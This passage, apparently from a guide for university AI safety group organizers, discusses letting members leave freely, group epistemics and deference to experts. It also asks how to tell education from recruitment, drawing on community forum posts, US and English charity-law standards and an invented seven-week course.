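If the group deletes everything, next year's committee may add the same student again. Keeping a list containing only addresses not to contact would prevent this. If the group has passed his details to a funder or another programme, it should pass on his request as well.

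### Giving up a role or a paid place

Someone who facilitates a course or takes a paid fellowship has made a promise to other people, so a group can reasonably ask for notice. The group should say beforehand how much notice it wants, what happens to the stipend and any housing, and who pays the fare home if someone leaves a retreat early. It shouldn't ask people to repay money for work they've already done, or give them a worse reference because they resigned. An organizer also can't leave freely if the group would collapse without her. Training a deputy would make it easier for her to leave and would help with succession, which *AI Safety University Organizing* called a significant challenge.

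Some advice on retaining people could make it harder for them to leave. Retention was one of CEA's three major goals in early 2021, according to *Retention in EA* by West, who worked there. The goal concerned people who had already pledged money or built careers around EA, so it didn't contradict the advice about newcomers. But when West asked about 20 people with experience of retention what helped, their suggestions included small grants, which work "more as a commitment contract than actual income". West passed this on without endorsing it. A commitment contract works by making it harder to stop. That is fine when someone asks for a deadline, but not when a funder uses it to keep someone who is having doubts.

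The cause itself can make leaving harder. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, a 2026 post by a participant in a summer residency in the San Francisco Bay Area, describes another resident who arrived fairly sure of making a major life change to work in the field, but quickly burned out and went back towards a more conventional path. Workload didn't seem to be the only reason, since people also talked about AI at lunch and lived with others who worked on it. A senior programme manager suggested to the post's author that the moral stakes make stepping away harder to justify to oneself.

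*Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports a survey of about 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and other high-stakes problems. Guilt troubled 56% of them, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The sample was small and self-selected, and the figures don't show how many people wanted to leave but felt unable to. According to the post about the residency, other high-pressure fields may also produce many of the same patterns. A group can't stop a member from feeling guilty about resigning, but it can avoid responding by reminding them how few people work on the problem.

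### Changing one's mind and keeping one's friends

A commenter on *University EA Groups Need Fixing* had helped restart a university EA club, then left because the other members wouldn't engage with criticisms of AI safety. The commenter was now "basically fully estranged from the club" and regretted this, having enjoyed everyone's company. They also felt sure they could have got funding by pretending to prioritize AI safety. This is only the commenter's account, and it isn't clear whether the others dropped the commenter or the commenter withdrew.

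Friendship strongly affects whether people stay. Twelve of West's interviewees named friends or community as a reason, more than named any other. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, personal contacts were the only factor that affected most respondents' likelihood of staying, for better or worse. These figures don't show whether people stay because they like their friends or because they would lose them by leaving. A group could learn more by asking members whether they would still see their friends in the group if they quit.

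No rule can require people to stay friends. In *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, a PauseAI organizer said she was giving up on influencing EA and told readers who worked for AI labs that "we will not be friends", though she would still help anyone who wanted to leave a lab. One reader who had donated $30,000 to PauseAI replied that writing off people like him was a mistake. Another commenter, who partly sympathized with her, thought that conformity and fear of social risk were the main reasons more people didn't openly oppose working at the labs. If so, people on both sides of the argument already face social consequences for disagreeing.

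She is entitled to choose her friends, and she believes lab employees are helping to endanger everyone. A student group has much less reason to make friendship depend on agreement, and can avoid doing so fairly easily. It can keep former members in the chat where people arrange lunch, avoid announcing departures, and never ask a departing member's friends to persuade them to stay. Organizers can also encourage members to keep up friendships outside the field, so they don't depend on one group for company.

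### Why people leave

Eleven of West's interviewees, about half, said members leave because they can't find a way to contribute. Nine mentioned poor cultural fit, disagreement over causes or conflict with other people, though only one of the nine mentioned causes. Seven pointed to a major life event, such as moving or having a child, and five to burnout or mental health. One thought that when heavily involved people leave, personal conflict is almost always part of the reason.

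Most of the interviewees ran groups outside universities, and they were describing other people's reasons for leaving. Someone who found an organizer pushy may well have given that organizer a different reason, such as being busy. The 2019 EA Survey's data on why highly engaged people left is also secondhand. It comes from 178 responses by people who knew them, and someone who had worked on the survey warned that its fixed list of answers probably skewed the results.

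Surveys of current members are even less help. *EA Survey 2022* (Sleegers and Moss, 2023) found that 84.1% of respondents expected to still be involved in three years, but people who had already left were unlikely to respond. Rethink Priorities has since tried to reach people who declined or left by asking members to refer them. Its appeal, *Help needed surveying non-EAs*, calls the existing information on why people don't engage "both limited and skewed".

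Public farewell posts give first-hand reasons for leaving, but few people write them. *Why I'm leaving* is by someone who had never been very active on the EA Forum but had always felt part of the community. They left because they thought the movement valued recruitment and funding far above concrete progress, and risked becoming "an intellectual pyramid scheme". Their complaint is about what the movement does with people after they join, and no follow-up message from an organizer would have answered it.

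### Half-joining

A friend of Hawking's went to an introductory EA talk and liked the idea. She now has a career that 80,000 Hours recommends, and often asks herself what an EA would do. She never joined, because the movement seemed "a bit totalising" and she felt she couldn't half-join. The Cambridge organizer who commented on the essay had also heard that membership was all or nothing. The organizer guessed that groups had spent so long looking for people who would make EA their "all" that they had never designed anything less intensive.

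People who have joined can get the same impression. *“Big tent” effective altruism is very important* describes a new member of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate part of their income. This person was already helping to run a local group, but left a conference "discouraged and embarrassed", feeling that they didn't earn enough for their donations to count and didn't belong unless they worked directly on the problems. West thought some people had left because they didn't suit any of the few recommended careers and wrongly assumed there was no place for them. A former organizer of a university EA group, though, recalled that about half the regular members had never taken the Giving What We Can pledge, and had never heard anyone press them to.

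The Cambridge organizer had come to prefer groups built around a single problem, which are "much more manageable commitments" and needn't become anyone's identity. AI safety groups are already built around a single problem, but they may still expect total commitment, especially if their organizers share Hawking's view that AI safety mainly needs fully committed people. That view may be a good reason to fund full-time researchers, but not to make part-timers feel like failures.

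Partial membership could be ordinary. A law student might come to one talk a month, with no plans to change career. A machine learning student might help debug a project while thinking that extinction is very unlikely. The group would tell each of them what it expected, such as turning up to the sessions they had signed up for. It wouldn't treat their involvement as the first step towards something larger, though they could ask to do more.

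Their reasons for helping needn't match the group's either. In *Effective Altruism*, the philosopher Amy Berg imagines a donor called Anne who supports reproductive care because of her own experiences and projects, though her money also does a lot of good by impartial standards. Berg asks whether a narrow version of effective altruism has room for Anne. A student group can accept the machine learning student's help without settling that question.

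### Attention and inactive members

McCurdy's advice to concentrate on the most committed members makes partial membership harder. The advice makes some sense, because an organizer with four spare hours a week can't meet everyone, and a student applying for a research programme may need one of those hours more than someone who enjoys the discussions. An organizer can divide her time unequally and still respect people's freedom to leave, as long as a member with doubts doesn't lose a friend along with the careers advice. Maya could offer careers advice to anyone who asks and let somebody else run the social events, so that her priorities don't decide who gets invited to dinner.

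Removing inactive members looks like a more direct conflict. Every organizer in the 2024 workshop poll agreed that groups should be selective in their membership, hold members-only events, and "kick members out when they have been inactive", and only one wanted to discuss it. But the claim combined three policies, and the guide's summary recommends the first two without mentioning removal, so it's hard to tell how many groups remove anyone.

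Removing inactive members can make leaving easier, because a student who has lost interest comes off the list without having to resign, and the organizers stop writing to her. The harm depends on what membership includes. Some organizers reserved social events, retreats, reading groups and research projects for members. In such a group, a student who stays away for a term because of exams or doubts could also lose her evenings with friends. If she knows this in advance, she may keep coming just to protect the friendships.

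A better policy would reserve only what is scarce or needs preparation, such as retreat places and research projects, and leave social events open. Membership would lapse after a set period, and the group would send the student one message saying she could return without reapplying or explaining herself. The group would become less exclusive, and organizers thought exclusivity helped on some campuses and did harm on others.

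## Encouraging people to judge for themselves

A student who is free to leave an AI safety group may still hold beliefs he picked up there and never examined. Organizers who want people to judge for themselves help them test the arguments about AI and treat doubters no worse than those who agree. People in the field discuss this as "epistemics", the habits by which a person or group forms and tests beliefs.

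### A retreat in California

*University EA Groups Need Fixing* was written by someone who had just resigned as president of Columbia's EA group. Three months after first getting involved, the author flew to San Francisco for an EA conference and then a retreat for organizers interested in longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority. People at the retreat talked about ideas the author knew nothing about, and the author mostly nodded and occasionally said "that makes sense". The author knew not to be swayed too much by any single conversation, but nearly everyone said that AI safety was the most important problem, and the author went home believing it. The author concluded "I got duped" several months later, after rereading criticisms of the movement.

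The author complains that nobody at the retreat could have checked the arguments, though they may have been good ones and the author allows that AI safety may be the most important problem. Conversation filled the five days, and a participant who left to read counterarguments would have missed the point of being there. Disagreeing with the organizers in an unfamiliar place also takes some courage. Reading counterarguments afterwards only partly helps, because by then the participant has picked up confidence from impressive people. The number of conversations probably misled the author too. If thirty people took their view from the same few researchers, their agreement is much weaker evidence than thirty separate judgements.

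Members also responded warmly when the author claimed to care about AI safety, and asked for reasons only once the author began to have doubts. One commenter had met a fairly new member who said they "should" believe AI safety was the top cause, but named mental health when asked for their real priority. Others remembered senior members in the San Francisco Bay Area pressing them hard for reasons, and one thought student organizers were more likely to let lazy agreement pass. Another commenter wanted groups to treat badly justified agreement the same way as badly justified disagreement. Maya would find that difficult, since most people notice flaws in arguments sooner when they reject the conclusion.

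As president, the author then did the same thing to others. In the last week of an introductory course, the author asked five participants to name the most pressing problem. One said climate change, two said global health and two said AI safety. The author urged the last two, who had no background in AI, to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and did not follow up with the other three.

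The author now thinks something has probably gone wrong when a beginner without that background chooses AI safety. Commenters rightly replied that two out of five is weak evidence of groupthink, and that nobody expects a student worried about the climate to have studied climate science. One commenter suggested checking whether the two students could explain their reasons in their own words or only repeat phrases they had heard. The follow-up is more troubling, because the author rewarded an answer without asking how the students had reached it.

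McCurdy replied in defence of retreats, saying that students rarely get time to think about big ideas and what they might change in their lives, and that at a retreat they can meet people who have acted on such ideas. Her own first retreats were intense and she often felt she didn't belong, but she was glad she had gone and that she had friends at home who could push back. She added that CEA's most common reason for declining to support a group was that its organizers agreed with the ideas without understanding the arguments. Interviewers tested organizers' understanding by raising several counterarguments.

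Screening organizers is worthwhile, but people at a retreat also need time to read. Maya could send out the readings beforehand, including one by a good critic, and leave half a day free. She could also encourage participants to reconsider what they came to believe at the retreat once they have been home for two weeks. *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025) describes a refund policy with the same delay. Participants can ask for their money back if, two weeks after getting home, they don't think the workshop was worth it.

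One commenter on *University EA Groups Need Fixing* was less sure that pressure is bad. The commenter argued that some people need a push before they act on unusual ideas, that many are later grateful and wish it had come sooner, and that gentler outreach might produce fewer such people. The commenter did not fully endorse this argument, and gratitude is weak evidence for it because people who regretted the push are less likely to have stayed to say so.

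### Selection or influence

The Columbia author suspected that the post exaggerated how much course facilitators sway people. Students who become highly engaged may have already held similar views, in which case the group selects people more than it influences them.

Selection alone can make a group look like what the author called a factory for people who care about existential risk. Suppose twenty students start a course, and five already think AI is the most pressing problem. If only eight stay, including all five of them, the share who hold that view rises from 25% to over 60% without anyone changing their mind.

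The retreat is hard to explain this way, since the author's views changed within days and again within months. But the author had applied to a longtermist retreat soon after discovering EA, and so was hardly a typical student. Both processes could easily be at work in the same group.

To distinguish selection from influence, an organizer would have to ask the same students the same questions before the course, at the end and six months later, including those who dropped out. If selection explains the pattern, individual answers will stay roughly the same while the membership changes, whereas influence would change the answers. News about AI could change them too, so the organizer would also need a comparison group. If a retreat has more suitable applicants than places, its organizer could choose among them by lottery and survey everyone in the lottery.

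Even a clear difference between winners and losers would not show that anything had gone wrong, because good arguments also change minds. As a further test, the organizer could randomly assign students to facilitators with different views and have every group read the same texts. If students tended to end up agreeing with their facilitator, something other than the readings would have persuaded them. The organizer could also ask each student for the best objection to their new view.

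Neither the author nor the commenters had data like this. The closest evidence came from someone who had decided against starting a group in Cyprus, partly for fear that it would converge on one cause, and facilitated an online course instead. Online participants had no local community to impress. Some went into AI safety, while others chose climate change or biological risks, or set up charities. A CEA staff member who worked on the online programme guessed that much of the trouble at Columbia came from how people treated one another, and that a better syllabus wouldn't fix it. Both impressions point towards influence, but people who choose an online course may differ from those who join a club.

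The answer affects what an organizer should do. More time to reflect would help against undue influence, but it would not help a group that loses its sceptics in the third week because they feel out of place. That group needs to make sceptics welcome, partly because the remaining members will otherwise hear fewer objections.

### Practices for a reading group

A 2023 EA Forum post listed a few remedies for AI safety groups. Its author worried that many people doing outreach were not experts in AI, and that participants could be convinced without understanding why.

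The list's simplest proposal is to read during the session. People who skim the text at home tend to rely on the facilitator's summary and leave with the conclusion but not the argument. When everyone reads together, the details are fresh and people can point to the sentence they doubt. The Harvard group described earlier spent about half its meetings this way. Because reading takes up session time, a typical introductory course would have to cut most of its reading, though participants might learn more from one article they had read properly.

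The facilitator can then open the discussion by asking someone to summarize the argument, and later ask for a strong case for or against it. This helps identify people who recognize a conclusion but couldn't reconstruct the reasoning. The exercise would be useful for experienced people as well as beginners. A commenter on the Columbia post had asked several people working full-time on longtermist projects for the strongest arguments against longtermism, and none had much of an answer. The commenter thought they may have found the case for longtermism as clear as the one for evolution, but still found this worrying.

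Students may resist arguing both sides. Another commenter had heard from a professor that undergraduates were increasingly afraid to argue an opposing view well, in case people thought they held it. Maya could assign sides by coin toss, so that the side a student argues doesn't show what they believe.

The list also recommends inviting disagreement, because participants often sense that the arguments for AI safety are "supposed" to be the right ones. Its author wanted people to voice even bad ideas, but still wanted those ideas challenged. But an invitation to disagree means little if the person making it can punish people for disagreeing, as a computer scientist called Arthur found.

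In *AIRCS Workshop*, Arthur describes AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a residential programme run by CFAR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He attended while MIRI was considering him for an internship. Shlegeris, then MIRI's recruiter, gave a talk comparing the power of computers with that of brains and of evolution, and asked the group what was wrong with it. Arthur's main objection was that programs don't work until someone has made a precise effort to make them work, so raw computing power proves little. He gave a smaller objection instead, partly because the main one was hard to convey. He also doubted that raising it would have helped his chances of getting the internship. When he questioned the size of the risk, a staff member told him that his questions showed he hadn't really understood the risk.

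Shlegeris replied in the comments on *AIRCS Workshop* that Arthur had somewhat misinterpreted several people. He had guessed beforehand that Arthur lacked the background in AI safety for an immediate job, and the workshop confirmed it. He agreed that combining a workshop with recruitment was awkward, and said he tried to be as open with applicants as he could. Arthur may have missed something, but then the staff member should have told him which step he had missed, since "you haven't understood" could be said in response to any doubt. A group that wants honest objections would also do better to hear them from people it isn't assessing.

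The last main proposal is that organizers should not go into conversations aiming to persuade people. An organizer with that aim will be tempted to choose arguments for their effect. The list's examples include quoting the share of researchers who expect a catastrophe without mentioning how widely experts disagree, and claiming that advanced AI systems will inevitably seek power whatever their goals. To avoid such mistakes, organizers can write an argument out in detail, examine it sceptically, and ask someone who knows machine learning whether current systems have the properties it assumes.

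The list's author would rather spend the effort helping motivated people apply for opportunities. The Columbia president came to regret a similar approach. Before Maya sends a keen student an application form, she should ask why he thinks AI safety matters, even though thinking about the question might change his mind.

The list's author gave several reasons why all this might be overrated. People may be able to do useful work without personally understanding why AI safety matters. Some who examine the arguments closely may end up confused and do nothing. Organizers might have better uses for their time, or their groups might already reason well enough. And because alignment researchers disagree about so much, what looks like bad reasoning may only be a different starting point.

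The first point is strong for some jobs. An accountant at a safety organization can do excellent work while taking the mission on trust, and so can an engineer whose manager chooses the problems. The point is much weaker for researchers who choose their own problems because, as the list's author notes, a mistaken picture of the danger leads to useless solutions. It is weakest for organizers, who pass their version of the argument on to everyone else. A confused student who does nothing has lost less than one who changes his degree for reasons he can't state. Researchers disagree, which is a good reason to check whether people can explain their view and to care less about which view they hold.

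### Deferring to experts openly

Nobody can check every claim about AI, so people have to defer, which means adopting a view because someone better informed holds it. *Deference Culture in EA* gives the example of John, who has read one book on EA, has a settled career and doesn't plan to get much more involved. He gives 10% to charities that GiveWell recommends, which the post describes as the ideal choice for someone with so little time to spend on the question. He can also stop donating whenever he likes. A student who abandons medicine for AI safety risks far more on other people's judgement and should check more for himself.

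People judging AI risk for themselves must also decide whom to trust, and that choice can determine what they conclude. According to *Large epistemological concerns I should maybe have about EA*, people who think the risk is bad science fiction seldom spend years studying it, so most specialists believe in it. The post compares them with cryptocurrency enthusiasts, who know far more about crypto than outsiders do but chose the field because they liked it. Its author would rather trust smart, ethical people who had taken enormous bribes to study crypto, regardless of what they thought of it beforehand.

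Nobody has run that experiment on AI risk. Maya can get a little closer by asking thoughtful people in neighbouring fields. For example, a commenter on the Columbia post wrote in 2023 that most researchers at the Global Priorities Institute, an academic centre at Oxford with close ties to EA, were fairly sceptical of existential risk from AI. Newcomers may not meet such people by chance. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes young researchers who can train, get funding and publish their work without leaving the field's "ideological island". Many outsiders who dismiss the risk have never looked at it closely, so they are not neutral either.

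*Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models* (Buck Shlegeris, 2020) recommends keeping track of which steps in an argument you are taking on faith. Someone doing outreach might tell a student, "I've worked through why an AI could end up with goals its makers didn't intend, but I'm trusting other people on how soon that could happen." The student then knows which part the speaker can defend and which part to ask someone else about.

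Saying that an opinion is borrowed also protects everyone else. A researcher who simulated different kinds of deference reported that following the crowd tends to make a person's beliefs more accurate, but that others may mistake the borrowed opinion for independent evidence. If ten members take their estimate of one in three from Maya, a newcomer will hear the same estimate from eleven people, though only Maya worked it out.

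People don't always notice that they are deferring. *Tools for deferring gracefully* lists some signs, such as feeling nervous about saying the opposite, or feeling pleasantly superior to a newcomer who hasn't heard what informed people think.

A group can also disguise a membership rule as a fact. Salamon's essay *Narrative Syncing* uses its title as a name for this, covering sentences that sound like information but really establish what "we" say around here. Participants at the AI risk workshops used to ask her which careers would help. Some seemed frustrated when she replied that she wasn't really sure. Naming a few standard options satisfied them but left her feeling "vaguely dirty". She came to think they had been asking which careers would make the group accept them as real members. She would now tell them that the group has no approved answer, then offer her own view, warning that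 she may change it and that others disagree. Her main worry about presenting membership rules as facts is that people stop voicing doubts about a claim once it has become a test of belonging.

### Teaching methods without pressing a conclusion

Another commenter on *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, who had worked with CFAR, proposed restricting which ideas are introduced in intensive settings. CFAR's workshops deliberately created the same heightened atmosphere as the Columbia author's retreat, because it made people willing to change their minds. The commenter thought this was inherently risky, but was impressed that the ideas introduced in that state were always about how to think better. Many staff were convinced that AI was dangerous, yet the commenter never heard them discuss how to apply the techniques to AI safety.

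The restriction makes sense because people in that state are open to bad ideas as well as good ones. Participants can take a method home, try it on an ordinary problem and drop it if it doesn't work, but they can't test a belief about human extinction this way.

One former participant's story suggests that CFAR's ordinary workshops did respect the restriction. A workshop ten years earlier had finally got this person to study how to contribute to AI capabilities (making AI more powerful), and they now thought CFAR had done a bad thing. This probably wouldn't have happened if staff had been pressing AI safety on everyone.

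But the restriction didn't apply to another programme CFAR helped run, the one Arthur attended, which combined the same kind of atmosphere with lectures on AI risk. In *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019), CFAR's staff said that much of their work was finding and training people for research on AI alignment, though they wouldn't have wanted to do only that. A former staff member, commenting on *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, wrote that the AI workshops were explicitly a recruitment programme for MIRI, as their website had stated. Salamon had told Arthur that recruiting for MIRI was only part of the purpose. About a quarter of the content was Circling, a group exercise in putting one's feelings into words. The former staff member wrote that it could feel callous to spend days in deep personal conversation with someone and then quickly decide in a meeting that they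 hadn't made the cut, but thought that the team had handled this well and knew of nobody it had mistreated.

Even a workshop that never mentions AI can favour a conclusion about it. Leah, who taught at CFAR for a year, recalled that some colleagues worked there because they saw it as their best way to reduce existential risk. One of CFAR's leaders later admitted wanting to teach Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, partly because people seemed to need it to follow the argument about AI. The same motive influenced which participants CFAR accepted. Teaching the theorem did no harm, because it is true and useful on any subject. Choosing participants for the conclusions they might reach is more worrying, because they can't see it happening.

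In 2025, Salamon conceded that CFAR had done things that were "kinda common" but distorted how groups think, and suspected that some participants had suffered subtle damage to their skills and outlook. She planned to draw on several schools of thought, treat participants as fellow hobbyists with their own ideas, and avoid "emergency mode" about AI. Another commenter had found the earlier events very helpful but often damaging to group thinking, and doubted that a series of separate fixes would solve the underlying problem.

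An AI safety retreat can't fully follow the restriction, because AI is its subject. Funders also want participants to reach conclusions. Kairos values short workshops because they get people to work on AI safety full-time. Maya could still control when she asks for a decision. She could spend a weekend teaching the arguments, with a guest who rejects them, and accept no applications or pledges until everyone has been home for two weeks. She should then send one reminder, in case people have forgotten. If far fewer people apply than seemed eager on Sunday night, she will have some idea of how much the setting contributed.

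## Telling education from recruitment

An AI safety course can teach people a great deal and still exist mainly to find them jobs in the field. Education here means helping people understand a subject well enough to judge it. Recruitment means finding suitable people and moving them into a group or a career. An introductory course often does both at once. A facilitator who asks a student why an AI might deceive its makers is teaching him, and she also learns how well he reasons. If she later recommends him for a research programme, the discussion will have served as an interview, even if neither of them thought of it as one.

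University departments constantly recruit from the students they teach. A chemistry lecturer offers her best undergraduates summer jobs in the lab, and nobody minds. But unlike her students, who already accept that chemistry is real, newcomers to AI safety are still deciding whether the danger is real, and their teacher usually hopes they will conclude that it is.

### What supporters and students hear

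Supporters of AI safety outreach hear mostly about jobs. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* first lists projects that help "new talent get into work" on those risks. Covarrubias and Topaz launched Kairos with a focus on "strengthening the early career talent pipeline". Kairos' *Start an AI safety group with the Pathfinder Fellowship* describes a fellowship that prepares organizers and their members "for careers in the field". The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a Kairos-funded search for students to found new groups, praises the MIT and Harvard groups, among others, for growing from paper-reading groups into "some of the field's strongest talent pipelines". Its organizers add that top students quite often go from "vaguely interested student" to full-time employee within 6 to 12 months.

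The largest course provider, BlueDot Impact, uses the same language. It began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge and has since taught more than 10,000 people, mostly through free online courses. According to its *About us* page, its mission is to "build the workforce that protects humanity". In a profile for job seekers, it says its goal "isn't just to educate people" but to get them working on the problems. BlueDot Impact (2025) told prospective staff that their job would be to look for gaps in the field, then recruit, train and place exceptional people to fill them.

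Groups vary much more in what they tell students. BlueDot Impact is as frank with them as with everyone else, and its advertisement for *AGI Strategy* promises a "launchpad for your AI safety career". AI Safety UCI, a student group at the University of California, Irvine, calls its course "your first step in exploring a career in technical AI safety research". The MIT group MAIA's *Get Involved* page describes its course as a way to understand why the field matters, and lists "Opportunities and careers in AI safety" last of six topics. Durham AI Safety's *Our Programs* page offers seminars in a "low-pressure environment" where people can ask "dumb" questions.

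The gap is widest at Harvard. In *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team*, the founders told supporters that they wanted undergraduates to pursue careers in technical AI safety, and that it was useful to think of their programmes as a funnel with more safety researchers at the end. The spring 2026 course page of the group, now called AISST, is titled *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*. It lists the topics, the dinners and the machine learning students should already know, but doesn't mention that aim. The current organizers may want something different from what the founders wanted four years earlier. If they want the same thing, students would learn more about the group's hopes from the announcement than from the course page.

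People who ask for money emphasize what the funder wants to pay for, so what a group tells its funders doesn't necessarily reveal its real purpose. A university can honestly tell its donors about future leaders and its applicants about the library. Similarly, a devoted teacher may write "talent pipeline" in a grant application only because funders respond to the phrase.

### Intention, content and success

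Someone trying to classify a course could look at what the organizer intends, what the course includes, or what the organizer counts as success.

Most organizers intend both to educate and to recruit, so their intentions don't reliably distinguish the two. BlueDot Impact's advertisement for its 2023 course, *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, offered participants space to "engage, evaluate and debate these arguments" and, in the next sentence, a chance to explore their next steps in the field. A few months earlier, BlueDot Impact had explained that people who studied the material together and looked at careers were "more likely to make this leap" into the field. Wanting people to debate an argument doesn't contradict hoping they will act on it.

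Intentions also predict teaching quality poorly. An organizer with no interest in recruiting may teach a one-sided course because she has never read a good critic, while one who badly wants recruits may teach fairly because she wants recruits who can think. A sharper version of the test is whether an organizer would be disappointed if a student understood everything and concluded that the danger is small. A teacher would have succeeded with that student, but a recruiter would have failed. Many honest organizers would admit to feeling both pleased and disappointed, and a dishonest one could easily claim to be pleased.

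Outsiders can check content more easily. In MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), seven of the eight weekly sessions cover technical and policy topics, and the eighth covers research and careers. That proportion would look normal in an engineering degree. The syllabus for BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* has five units. The fourth includes a topic called "Examining the objections", and in the fifth, "Start Contributing", participants choose a focus and make a plan.

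Such titles don't show how good the objections are or who will be there to press them. BlueDot Impact turns away more than half of those who apply. Its *Is the AGI strategy course right for you* warns that the course is "not for passive learners" and tells applicants to ask themselves, "Will I act on this fully within six months?" It advises people who haven't yet thought seriously about the risks to take a two-hour introduction first. This is sensible if the aim is to find people who will act, but it means that participants examine the objections alongside others chosen partly for their readiness to act. The course would be different if another provider taught the same syllabus to a group of doubters.

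A purely technical course can also be used to recruit. *AI safety groups should imitate career development clubs*, a forum post by someone who had run marketing for Columbia's EA group, argued that ambitious students want to build careers and have little interest in philosophical discussion. Its model was ML @ Berkeley, a machine learning club that admits about 7% of applicants and whose 50 or so members put in 15 hours a week. A commenter worried that a safety group offering research projects would attract students who mainly wanted to make AI more powerful. Someone replied with the suggestion that students first take a training programme of papers and coding assignments, where organizers could gauge how much each participant cared about the risk and consider that when choosing who went on to research. The same person said the programme must have real technical content, because relabelling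 an ordinary reading course as research training would be misleading. But a student could complete every assignment without realizing that the organizers were also assessing his attitude to AI risk.

An organizer's measure of success is harder to disguise, at least from funders. Kairos recently used an AI agent to search for past participants who now work full-time on AI safety, and reported about 80 after staff checked each result by hand. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, the Vancouver organizers counted at least four people who were working on AI safety because of the group and at least 15 who took the idea more seriously. None of these counts would include a student who thought hard about the arguments and came to take them less seriously.

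A program that reports how many participants found jobs may still be educational. Law schools, for example, teach law and also publish employment figures. Jobs are easier to count than understanding, so an organizer may report them for lack of a better measure. Other measures can also be used for both education and recruitment. A handbook from the Centre for Effective Altruism uses anecdotal evidence to rank ways of advertising by "applicants per hour", and an evening Spanish class could rank its advertising the same way.

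How an organizer measures success is probably the best predictor of what she will neglect. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that almost 1,000 of the 7,000-plus people BlueDot has reached now work full-time on AI safety. It estimates that if the courses raised each of those 1,000 people's chance of entering the field by about 10%, BlueDot could take credit for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The other 6,000 people add nothing to this total, although some may have learned just as much. An organizer who judged her course by this total would have little reason to improve it for them.

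### Two legal standards

Tax and charity regulators have to decide when advocacy counts as education, because educational organizations get special privileges. The two standards below are useful for comparison because the officials who wrote them had no stake in the argument about AI. They weren't written for AI safety, though, and because they apply to whole organizations, they don't settle whether a particular course is acceptable.

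In the United States, a federal regulation allows an organization that argues for a position to count as educational if it gives a "sufficiently full and fair exposition of the pertinent facts" for people to form their own opinion. In 1980 an appeals court held, in a case brought by a feminist newspaper, that this was unconstitutionally vague. Three years later the same court ruled against the National Alliance, a white supremacist group, and remarked that the tax authority's "methodology test" made the rule less vague. The authority then published the test as the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 86-43* (1986). It looks at how an organization argues and takes no position on whether the organization is right. Any of four features counts against the organization:

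- A significant portion of its communications presents views "unsupported by facts".
- The facts it offers are "distorted".
- It makes substantial use of "inflammatory and disparaging terms", and bases its conclusions more on strong feelings than on objective evaluation.
- It does not consider the audience's "background or training in the subject matter".

An organization with one of these features may still qualify in exceptional circumstances. The Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(3) Organizations* explains that an organization that presents only its own side can also qualify if it gives people the facts they need to reach their own conclusions. The legal scholar Reed (2017) argues that the published test is still too vague, and discusses the presentation of opposing viewpoints as a "fifth factor" beyond the four published ones. Under those four alone, an accurate and calm course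 pitched at the right level could pass without assigning any work by critics.

England and Wales have a stricter standard. The Charity Commission's *The Advancement of Education for the Public Benefit* allows education to start from values that informed people generally share, but students must be able to "make up their own minds on controversial issues". If the purpose of giving people information is "to persuade people to form specific conclusions", the Commission does not regard it as education. It says the same of raising awareness to build support for a campaign. The Commission still accepts that promoting a view may serve some other charitable aim.

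The Charity Commission's *Analysis of the law underpinning The Advancement of Education* (2008) discusses a court case that shows the line between a shared value and a controversial one most clearly. The court accepted that an educational body could start from the premise that peace is preferable to war, but promoting unilateral disarmament was political because people disagreed about whether it was the way to get peace. By analogy, a course could take for granted that AI shouldn't kill anyone, but not that the danger is large enough to build a career around or that governments should halt AI development.

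A course can still have a point of view. The law firm Mills & Reeve describes a case in which the Commission examined a charity's report on Brexit. The charity was free to write from a free trade perspective, but it should have made clear that free trade was only one possible outcome and given balanced reasons for choosing it. An AI safety organizer could likewise tell students in the first ten minutes that the readings mostly come from people who fear a catastrophe, why she chose them, and who disagrees.

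The Charity Commission's *Regulatory alert issued to charitable think tanks* (2018) gave think tanks a simpler check. An event is acceptable if several people with a range of views address the audience, and unacceptable if every speaker has the same view. The Commission has since withdrawn the alert. Few student groups could find a sceptic for every dinner, but one or two a term should be possible.

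Neither regulator objects to preparing people for jobs. The Commission explicitly includes vocational training in education, and none of the four American criteria concerns careers. A nursing course can steer every student into nursing because they enrolled for that. But an AI safety career makes much less sense to someone who rejects a disputed belief, so a course that pushes students toward the career also pushes them toward the belief.

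### An invented course

Suppose Maya's group runs a seven-week course for eight students. It is invented, though most of its parts resemble real ones. This is the advertisement:

> Is AI dangerous? Students of any subject are welcome to join us for seven weeks of reading and argument, with free dinner. You can look at the evidence and make up your own mind.

The syllabus is as follows:

| Week | Topic |
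|---|---|
| 1 | How language models work |
| 2 | How fast AI is improving |
| 3 | Why AI systems might pursue goals nobody intended |
| 4 | Misuse of AI in hacking and biology |
| 5 | Research on controlling and inspecting AI systems |
| 6 | Laws and treaties, with one essay by a critic |
| 7 | What you can do |

In the final session, a researcher from a safety organization talks about her job. Each student then writes a one-page plan for the next six months and reads it aloud. The next morning, Maya sends three of the eight an email like this one:

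> Hi Sam, you asked some of the sharpest questions in the group. I think you'd have a good chance of getting into a paid research programme this summer, and I'd be glad to recommend you. Applications close on Friday. Are you free to talk tomorrow?

The other five get a thank-you note and a link to the mailing list. Maya reports to her funder how many people finished the course and how many applied for research programmes.

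She wants all eight students to understand the arguments, but she also hopes one or two will become researchers. If Sam had asked equally sharp questions and decided the danger was small, she would have enjoyed the discussion but not written to him.

Most of the content is teaching. Someone who disagreed with Maya about the size of the danger could teach the first five weeks with few changes. The critic gets part of one evening. The seventh week, "What you can do", is different because it assumes that the student has answered yes to the question in the advertisement. A student who has answered no must either say so in front of everyone or make up a plan.

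The course is recruitment by Maya's measure of success, because her report would be the same if the students had applied without learning anything.

The course would probably do well on the American test, because the readings offer evidence and nobody rants. Its most likely fault is that the papers in week 5 may assume knowledge of machine learning, in which case Maya has invited students of any subject without considering their training. The test doesn't cover the email.

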